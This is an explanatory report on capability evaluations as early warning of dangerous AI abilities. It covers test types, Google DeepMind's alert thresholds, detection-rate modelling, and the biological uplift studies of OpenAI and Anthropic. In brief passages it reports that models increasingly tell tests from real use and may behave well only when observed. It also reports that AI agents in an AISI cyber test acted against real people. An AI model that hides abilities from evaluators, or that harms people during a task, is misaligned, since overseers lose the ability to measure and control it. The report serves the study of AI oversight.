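# Capability evaluations as early warning of dangerous AI abilities, and what they cost

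## What capability evaluations are and what makes one an early warning

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The companies that train the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, routinely test them for commercial reasons, because customers want to know whether a new model writes better code than the last one. These companies and a few governments also test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe, large-scale harm if somebody misused them or if the model acted on its own. Examples include helping a novice build a biological weapon and breaking into a power company's network. The ability to speed up AI research also counts, though less directly, because it would lead to the other abilities sooner.

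Developers need such tests because a model learns its abilities in training instead of having them programmed in, and developers find out what those abilities are only afterwards, sometimes long afterwards. The hope is that evaluations can provide early warning, meaning that an evaluator detects a dangerous ability soon enough, and tells the right people clearly enough, for protections to be in place before harm is possible. Much of this depends on people who never see the test.

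### Ability, danger and tendency

Many capability evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes evaluations by purpose. Commercial evaluations measure performance, while safety evaluations assess risk. Both may use the same tasks. For example, a question about how viruses copy themselves can test how good a model is as a study aid or how much of a hazard it poses.

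*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". In Musheno's account, people who want to do harm already have some of the money, training, materials and helpers they need, and AI may supply some of what is missing. A model can explain uranium enrichment to anybody, but it cannot supply centrifuges, so for most people the explanation changes nothing. It could matter more to a state with a civilian nuclear industry. A high score is therefore little evidence of danger until somebody has specified who would use the ability, for what, and what they currently lack.

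Ability also differs from tendency, which researchers call propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model that obediently helps a malicious user has a dangerous ability, but no tendency to misbehave. In practice the two are hard to separate. The experiments in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) covered four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of talking at length about unfamiliar subjects, and showed that models of similar ability performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their tendencies differed. A model may therefore do poorly on a task it is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Evaluators can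 observe only performance, so they try to close the gap through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra computing or further training to bring out a model's full ability.

### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of capability evaluation is a set of knowledge questions. A harmless example is "Which part of a cell builds proteins?", with four answers to choose from. Software can mark a long list of these questions, and the evaluator can reuse the list for every new model. The score doesn't measure whether anyone could do something with the knowledge.

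In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model a computer, some tools and a goal, and the model works through the steps alone. The goal might be to fix a small program that prints the wrong train times, with an automatic check afterward that the times are right. A cyber range is a much larger version of this, a simulated computer network in which evaluators test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end.

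In expert probing, or red-teaming, a specialist questions the model freely and follows up on interesting answers. For example, a baker testing how well a model diagnoses baking faults could describe a loaf that failed to rise, leave out one important detail, and see whether the model asks for it. Probing can reveal abilities that no fixed list of questions covers. But the results depend heavily on the specialist, and two specialists may reach different conclusions.

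The remaining kind of evaluation measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the means they already had. To measure it, researchers might take people who have never repaired a bicycle, randomly give half of them a model and web search and the other half only web search, and count how many in each half can fix a slipping gear within an hour. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists about 16 such studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of only 110. If researchers split 110 people evenly and a fifth of the control group succeeds, the model has to raise the success rate to about 45 per cent for the researchers to have a four-in-five chance of telling the effect from luck. The specialists also described models that changed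 during a study, and everyday use of AI that makes a clean control group hard to find.

Evaluators can run most of these tests before or after a developer adds safeguards to a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum calls a test without safeguards a maximal capability evaluation and a test with them a safeguard evaluation. Early warning requires the test without safeguards, because a refusal hides an ability without removing it, and someone may steal the model or find a way around the refusal.

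### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models and have more access to them than any outsider. They also have products to sell, and the Frontier Model Forum says companies should arrange "appropriate separation of duties" between the teams that build models and the teams that assess them. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its public release.

The British government founded its evaluation body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a directorate of the science department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. It is not a regulator, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

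Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at the Department of Commerce. CAISI grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Secretary decided to reform (NIST, 2025). The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page's title uses the centre's new name, part of a Trump administration campaign to replace "AI" with "SI" that Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* The centre's assessments up to the middle of 2026 carry the name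 CAISI. The centre also writes guidance on method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they cannot meet every objective. Later guidance on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is still a draft, published on 24 November 2026 and open for comment until February 2027.

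The best-known independent evaluator is METR, an American non-profit that measures how far AI models can work on their own. Universities, research institutes and specialist firms do similar work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often do it with limited access to the models, little information and not much time.

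### The case for testing ahead of the danger

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), written by 21 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, shaped the field. It addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the political order. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. It argues that developers should test whether a model has these capabilities and also whether it tends to use them harmfully, and it calls the second kind of test alignment evaluation.

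They did not expect the two kinds of test to develop at the same pace. Showing that a model will behave well requires testing it in a very wide range of situations, including some in which misbehaviour would be advantageous, and the model may behave well only while it is being observed. They therefore proposed a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its alignment has failed. Under this rule, a developer that gets a worrying capability result needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence about the model's behaviour before releasing it, even if the model seems well behaved.

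The warning was meant to come from weaker models. Before a large training run, a developer can test earlier and smaller models, plot how the results change with scale, and try to forecast what the planned model will do. During the run, researchers would repeat the tests at intervals. For this to work, the tests have to span a wide range of difficulty. If an evaluation includes only the full dangerous task, it gives no sign of progress until a model can already do the task. Easier versions and tests of component steps let evaluators see a model getting closer. This range of difficulty, more than the subject of the test, makes an evaluation an early warning rather than a detector of abilities that already exist. A concerning result could lead the developer to delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a smaller model instead.

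*An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), the accompanying post Google DeepMind published on 25 May 2023, set out a blueprint for evaluating models from before training to after release, with results feeding into decisions about training, deployment, public reporting and security. Its title was stronger than the wording of the paper, in which Shevlane and colleagues wrote of "early warning signs" that weaker models might give. They said the main reason these signs may not appear is that some abilities emerge only at larger scale, so trends across smaller models don't reveal them. Shevlane also conceded in the post that evaluation is "not a panacea". Whether the phrase "early warning system" fits depends on how often dangerous abilities emerge gradually, which no one could know in advance.

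### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm is a test that fails to detect an ability the model has. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Every test in those months that lacked such a prompt understated what the model could do. A newer cause of missed alarms is that models can tell tests from real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models do this more often than before, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

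Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into the simulated network has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and amount of computing used in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that safety arguments nonetheless often assume that a model which shows no dangerous ability in tests probably cannot do harm with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

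A false alarm signals an ability that is absent, or one that is present but does not matter. The second kind is harder to recognise. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The first result might therefore be a false alarm to someone worried about finished pathogens, though not to someone worried about written plans. The laboratory trial does not settle the matter, because a trial of that size can easily miss a moderate effect and newer models have since been released.

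When dangerous abilities are rare, a large share of alarms can be false even if the test is accurate. Suppose evaluators test 20 models in a year, two of which have the dangerous ability, and the test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. On average, it will raise 1.8 true alarms and 1.8 false ones, so half of all alarms will be false. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a model would remove some false alarms but miss more dangerous models. The right balance depends partly on who bears the consequences of each error. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a related point about choosing which companies should face audits, noting that some parties will bear the burden of needless scrutiny and others the risk from dangerous systems that escape it.

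### From measurement to protection

A capability evaluation leads to protection only if six steps succeed. Someone describes a threat, an evaluator measures an indicator of it, a developer or government sets a threshold, the result reaches the people who need it, someone with authority makes a decision, and protection is in place in time. If each step worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would work only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9^6). The steps also fail in different ways.

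Evaluators can only test for threats they have thought of, and what they measure is always a proxy for the ability that concerns them. Google DeepMind studied manipulation with a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model must lead an unsuspecting person to utter a chosen word. Skill at the game may or may not carry over to swaying a voter or an engineer. Testing can also be interrupted. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced the return of most evaluation activity on 1 October. Thresholds and reporting lines cannot make up for the measurements missed during such a pause.

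The danger threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger protection must be in place. An alert threshold is set lower, so a model that reaches it may be near the danger threshold. Google DeepMind uses both. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage such risks, but the wording of thresholds can defeat their purpose. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises the common practice of comparing a new model with existing models instead of with people working without AI. Each model then looks only slightly more dangerous than its predecessor, and capabilities can grow a lot over several models without anyone declaring a threshold crossed. Many thresholds also don't make clear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

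Even a clear result may go unpublished. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy. Shevlane and colleagues gave good reasons for withholding results, warning that rivals could learn they were falling behind and attackers could learn what is possible. As one possible policy, they suggested that developers report important alignment problems to one another promptly, but report dangerous capabilities when a model passes certain thresholds, which could be set high. Developers would keep further detail back until release. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead proposes a standing channel through which developers would pass such findings to government defenders, and urges developers to build working relationships with them.

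People who receive a warning must decide what to do on incomplete evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. One answer is the if-then commitment, in which a developer states beforehand which protections will follow if a model shows a given ability. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), these commitments settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. The paper argues that governments need the equivalent, and must know well before a threshold is crossed who will act, and with what authority, money and expertise.

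The last factor is warning time, the interval between an alert and the moment the dangerous ability is available to those who could misuse it. A developer can lengthen it by holding a model back, but only until someone else releases a comparable one. AISI has found that the cyber abilities of two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resemble those of closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI also wrote in October 2026 that risks now emerge during development, before pre-deployment testing would usually take place, so the available time may start running sooner than it used to.

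This report judges the cases from 2024 to 2026 by three measures taken from this chain. The first is warning time, in days or months where the record allows. The second is reach, meaning who learned of the result and whether they got it in a usable form. The third is response, meaning what those people then did. A reasoned decision that existing protection is enough counts as a response, even if nothing visible changes.

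## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and how much warning time they buy

Google DeepMind has had an early warning system for dangerous capabilities since May 2024, when it published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". The amount of notice depends on how fast abilities grow, how often the company tests and how far below the danger threshold it sets the alarm.

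### Critical levels and the alert below them

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026. The company calls its danger thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need. There are levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and AI research. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The baseline for comparison is a world without generative AI, not earlier models. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

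"Early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to one of these levels. Google DeepMind runs them before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and again if a later version is capable enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. The testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that people are likely to use with it later.

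Each critical level has a lower alert threshold, and a model that reaches it may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, the company studies how close the danger is, consults experts and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on protections such as tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it), training to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring of users. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible after a false alarm, but it also allows the company to respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it.

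Two details limit how much warning time an alert can give. The framework's glossary describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than critical levels but gives no figure for the gap. Google DeepMind also reserves the right to wait until a model reaches the critical level before choosing specific protections, because it cannot always foresee what will be appropriate. If it waits that long, little preparation will happen between the alert and the danger.

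### How far below the danger the alert must sit

Suppose a model's ability doubles every d months, evaluators test every t months and protection takes r months to prepare. In the worst case, ability passes the alert threshold the day after a test. Nobody notices for t months, and protection takes another r months after that. Meanwhile ability grows by a factor of

2^((t + r)/d)

and the alert must sit at least that far below the danger threshold. The table gives this factor for some illustrative numbers.

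| Ability doubles every | Tests every 3 months, 6 months to prepare | Tests every month, 6 months to prepare | Tests every 3 months, protection ready in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 23 | 11 | 2.8 |

Preparing protections in advance helps more than testing three times as often at every growth rate in the table. The last column is also closest to Google DeepMind's definition of an alert, which is meant to cover the time until the next assessment and adds no time for preparation. An alert set that close to the danger works only if the protections already exist or the company holds the model back until they do.

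A developer that underestimates how fast ability grows will get too little warning. If it expects ability to double every seven months, it will set the alert a factor of 2.4 below the danger threshold. If ability instead doubles every four months, that margin lasts about five months, and up to three of them may pass before the next test. The developer could then have as little as two months for work that takes six. If ability doubles every two months, the model can cross the danger threshold before anyone tests it again. Setting the alert 23 times below the threshold would avoid this, but many models that are nowhere near dangerous would then trigger it.

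Ability grows in steps, one model at a time, but the formula assumes smooth growth. A large enough step can carry a new model from below the alert threshold to above the danger level in a single release. The formula also needs a scale on which "twice as able" means something. In cybersecurity, the attacker's costs could serve as that scale, because a cost can be halved. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years, split each into seven phases, and asked specialists what every phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably take over. It is much harder to say what "twice as helpful" would mean for somebody building a chemical weapon, and for CBRN risks the company relies on an overall judgement by experts.

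### How often to test

Version 3.1 sets no fixed interval between tests. A new model or a material gain in ability triggers them, so the pace of releases largely determines t. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of short documents summarising each model's design and tests, gives a rough idea of that pace. Eight main language models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, have cards dated between 18 November 2025 and 13 October 2026. The gaps between them ranged from 20 to 89 days and averaged 47. If every release brought a full round of tests, t would be about a month and a half, but the framework requires a full round for a later version only when its abilities have grown materially.

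Anthropic used to set explicit intervals between tests. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. The second version, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but changed the three months to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic moved to regular risk reports, due every three to six months.

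A rule based on computing power triggers tests sooner when a company scales up faster. However, better elicitation can bring out more ability without new training, which is why Anthropic's early rules also required tests at set time intervals. Google DeepMind's trigger is based on ability itself, which is closer to what matters, but the company must first notice that ability has changed. It relies partly on general benchmark scores for this, and a narrow dangerous skill could improve without changing those scores much.

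### When the tests themselves are imperfect

The arithmetic so far assumes that a test detects an ability as soon as a model has it. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) drop that assumption and work out how late imperfect tests would detect an ability.

They place all dangers on a single scale, y, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. Every stretch of the scale has a sensitivity, k, which is high where evaluators have many good tests and low where they have few. A test aimed above the model's true ability always fails, so the model has no false alarms. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test has found the ability. It is a lower bound, since the true ability, y_t, may be higher if the tests in between missed it. The probability that the estimate is no higher than a given level ŷ is

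F(ŷ) = exp(−∫k(u)du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t.

This is the chance that every test between ŷ and the true ability detects nothing, and it shrinks as evaluators add sensitivity in that range. If the danger threshold is y\*, evaluators will probably miss the crossing at first, because hardly any tests lie between the threshold and the model's true ability. As ability grows, more tests fall in that gap. If sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of still having missed the crossing is e^(−k(y_t − y\*)).

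In their worked example the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and ability rises by one unit per time step. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The strong set detects the crossing after half a step on average and the weak set after one and a half. The weak set never detects it in just under 10 per cent of cases. (Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results.)

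They then suppose that evaluators have built few tests for dangers beyond level 6, so sensitivity there drops to 0.1. The strong set misses the crossing only about 10 per cent of the time, because it still has one well-tested stretch just above the threshold. The weak set now misses it about 41 per cent of the time (e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 0.41). If the threshold lies in the thinly tested region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time. In this model detection can only happen after the crossing, so it depends mostly on the tests just beyond the threshold, and good tests up to the threshold are not enough.

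Evaluators who test only beyond level 6 detect the crossing about one step later than those who spread their tests evenly, and until then their estimate is far too low. Bova and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should be split between tests near current ability and harder ones.

They also simulate a developer under competitive pressure that funds new tests well at first and then cuts back. The estimate is accurate for a while, but it falls behind quickly once models outgrow the tests from the well-funded period. In their simulation this happens just past the danger threshold, and the crossing will most likely go unnoticed. This pattern is nasty because the early accuracy gives everybody reason to trust the tests.

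None of these numbers is an estimate for a real developer. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, but could not readily derive sensitivities from them. The model is still useful for correcting the earlier arithmetic. If one step on its scale is one doubling of ability, an average delay of half a step raises the margin needed in the four-month case from 4.8 to 6.7, and a delay of one and a half steps raises it to about 13.

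### What the Gemini alerts led to

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach an alert threshold, in cybersecurity, in the first half of 2025. The company released the model before publishing the details. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model card was still unpublished, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". The spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release.

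Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose card dates from 1 August 2025, also reached the cyber alert threshold and was the first model to reach the one for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level for CBRN as well. The company's rule is to treat such a model as possibly dangerous and protect it accordingly. Further analysis later placed the model below the critical level, but until then the company had to assume that it may have had no warning time. The formula cannot handle a jump in a single release from below the alert threshold to possibly reaching the critical level.

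Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, and in November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert. Yet the model did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting. The revised framework put more weight on the harm a model would add in the real world and less on ability in isolation. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate but lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. This distinction is reasonable, and the company kept its protections in place. But when a model no longer reaches an alert because the threshold has moved, the result is hard for outsiders to interpret. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing. People under a deadline dismiss a first warning as a false positive,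 then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. There is no evidence that this happened with Gemini 3 Pro, but outsiders have little information with which to check.

Nine months later, a model reached the CBRN alert threshold again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for a model in the company's cheaper line, reports that some expert testers drew accurate and usable information from the model at every stage of both weapons scenarios they tried. Average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model towards certain details, so the company placed it above the alert threshold and below the critical level. It also placed the model below the tracked level, even though that level stands for less severe harm. Either the alert threshold for severe harm is lower than the tracked level for significant harm, or the two are not on one scale. The second possibility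 would be a problem for the formula and for Bova and colleagues, because both need a single scale.

The cyber alert, by contrast, has stayed on. Gemini 3 Pro reached it. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in February 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in August. None of them reached the critical level. The warning has lasted more than 13 months, counting from the June 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro's card, well beyond the nine months in the illustrative example. The margin may have been generous, or the abilities that matter for real attacks may have grown slowly.

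However, an alert that every new flagship model triggers no longer shows how close the danger is. People need the underlying scores for that, and in November 2025 these had a gap. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's cyber benchmark, but solved none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The first set could register almost no further progress and the second had not yet registered any, so a later model could be considerably more dangerous and barely change either score. Bova and colleagues describe the same situation, a gap between two well-tested ranges, and find that evaluators are then more likely to be taken by surprise.

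Google DeepMind released all of these models. From Gemini 3 Pro onward, it said its response to each alert was to continue deploying protections, and it released Gemini 3.7 Flash with updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse. That counts as a response, but the word "continue" leaves it unclear how much the alerts changed what the company did.

Google staggered the release of Gemini 4 Argon. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported on 30 September that access would begin with a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence and widen once Google was satisfied that the model was robust. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general access on 13 October. Defenders therefore had a 13-day head start, enough to find and patch some weaknesses but much shorter than the six months of preparation assumed in the example. Google's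 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also lists a trusted-access programme called Fairwind among the protections. Under the framework, a small release to trusted testers can come before the full assessment if the company's reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable.

### What an alert on ability leaves out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI, sets a broader standard than an alert on capability. They scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their view, a developer should watch key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, and tie each to an indicator of whether the protections work. Capability is only one such proxy. They point out that the threat can change while a model's abilities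 stay the same, for instance when attackers find a new method or build better tools around an existing model. A developer that watches only capability would get no alert in such a case. A rise in attempted misuse might give earlier notice than another round of tests.

Google DeepMind considers past incidents and attempted misuse when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and its alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments and other information. But nearly all of these thresholds are meant to anticipate a level of ability. The exception is the critical level for accelerating AI research, which a model reaches only after people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. This level has the strength of measuring a real effect, but the acceleration is already under way by the time the effect is visible. Anthropic's comparable threshold also covers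 acceleration that the company expects but has not yet seen.

The twelve frameworks scored between 8 and 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" being used without measurable conditions. Google DeepMind has revised its framework since that study, but both words are still central to it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the new version, calls the tracked levels and tighter security welcome but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

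Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. An alert alone does not meet that condition, and neither does a critical level that the company believes it has under control. The company may consult governments earlier, but has not promised to. Officials may therefore have to learn of an alert from a model card, and the company published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card only after releasing the model to the public.

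## Biological weapons: from OpenAI's 2024 study to precautionary safeguards

In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment on whether its GPT-4 model helped people plan a biological attack. The experiment found a slight effect at most. By July 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models under stronger protections, because neither could still be confident that its newest model was safe without them.

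### The experiment with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a randomised study with 100 participants. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The researchers assigned 25 experts and 25 students to use the internet alone, and the rest to use the internet plus GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the public version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get round its refusals.

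Participants had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks, one for each stage of an attack. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with expertise in biological threats, wrote the tasks and based each on a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

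Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. The model saved no time, and innovation scores were low with or without it. None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, although OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only measure. The experts' larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI, because, unlike the students, they had a version that never refused.

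The study could reliably detect only a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a difference has to be about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, even in a single comparison. OpenAI had a safety reason to keep the groups small, since every repeat of the study exposes more people to information about biological threats. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false positives, while a false negative about a dangerous ability may do far more harm.

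OpenAI wanted the study to serve as a "tripwire", but nobody knew how much improvement would be dangerous. The researchers tried counting the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10. On almost every task, more people reached that mark with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers were also surprised by how much dangerous material the participants found online without AI. Because bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI suggested that the main obstacles are probably access to a laboratory and the skill to use it. The study measured neither of these.

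Other early work had similar results. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review it in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and cite an exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams with an LLM produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams without one.

### Scores above the specialists

In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory. Candidates must pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so a random guess at a ten-statement question succeeds about once in a thousand tries. The best model scored 43.8 per cent. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent, according to Chan and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues,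 2026) reports that the leading model beat 94 per cent of the experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues.

This was a big change from 2024, when the question was whether a model added anything to a web search. But the test gives a model a clearly described problem in technical language, while a beginner whose experiment has failed must notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

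### Two decisions made under uncertainty

Anthropic acted first. A model crosses its danger threshold for CBRN weapons if it can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was well below this threshold, but it had improved on related tests and Anthropic expected later models to come close. The company therefore began preparing its next tier of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and activated it in May with the release of Claude Opus 4.

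Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company activated the protections for Opus 4 because it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold, but its policy requires the stronger protection unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on the related tests, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

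Anthropic had also run a small uplift trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that the model gave notable help and that this contributed to the decision. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI.

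The new protections included separate AI models that check prompts and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes the weights hard to steal unnoticed because the files are so large. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

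The warning time was about three months, measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had used results from a weaker model to prepare for a stronger one, much as Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Fortune (2025) reported on 19 June that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach "High", its danger threshold for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI said in a blog post that it was unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. Four weeks after the Fortune article, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer, with the safeguards for High capability switched on.

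A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the agent can do this, and calls the decision to treat it as High precautionary. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it even if no single step looked important. Comparing each model only with the one before could miss this cumulative change.

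The test results were mixed enough to explain the company's caution. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, but every model tested, including GPT-4o from 2024, beat the human average of 40 per cent. The test therefore could not separate the models OpenAI was worried about from those it was not. ChatGPT agent got the best score yet on finding mistakes in published laboratory instructions, but fell short of the median expert's 42 per cent. On an unpublished test of hands-on know-how, all the models beat the 63 per cent threshold for the top fifth of experts with doctorates, but none matched the 80 per cent that experts achieved by consensus.

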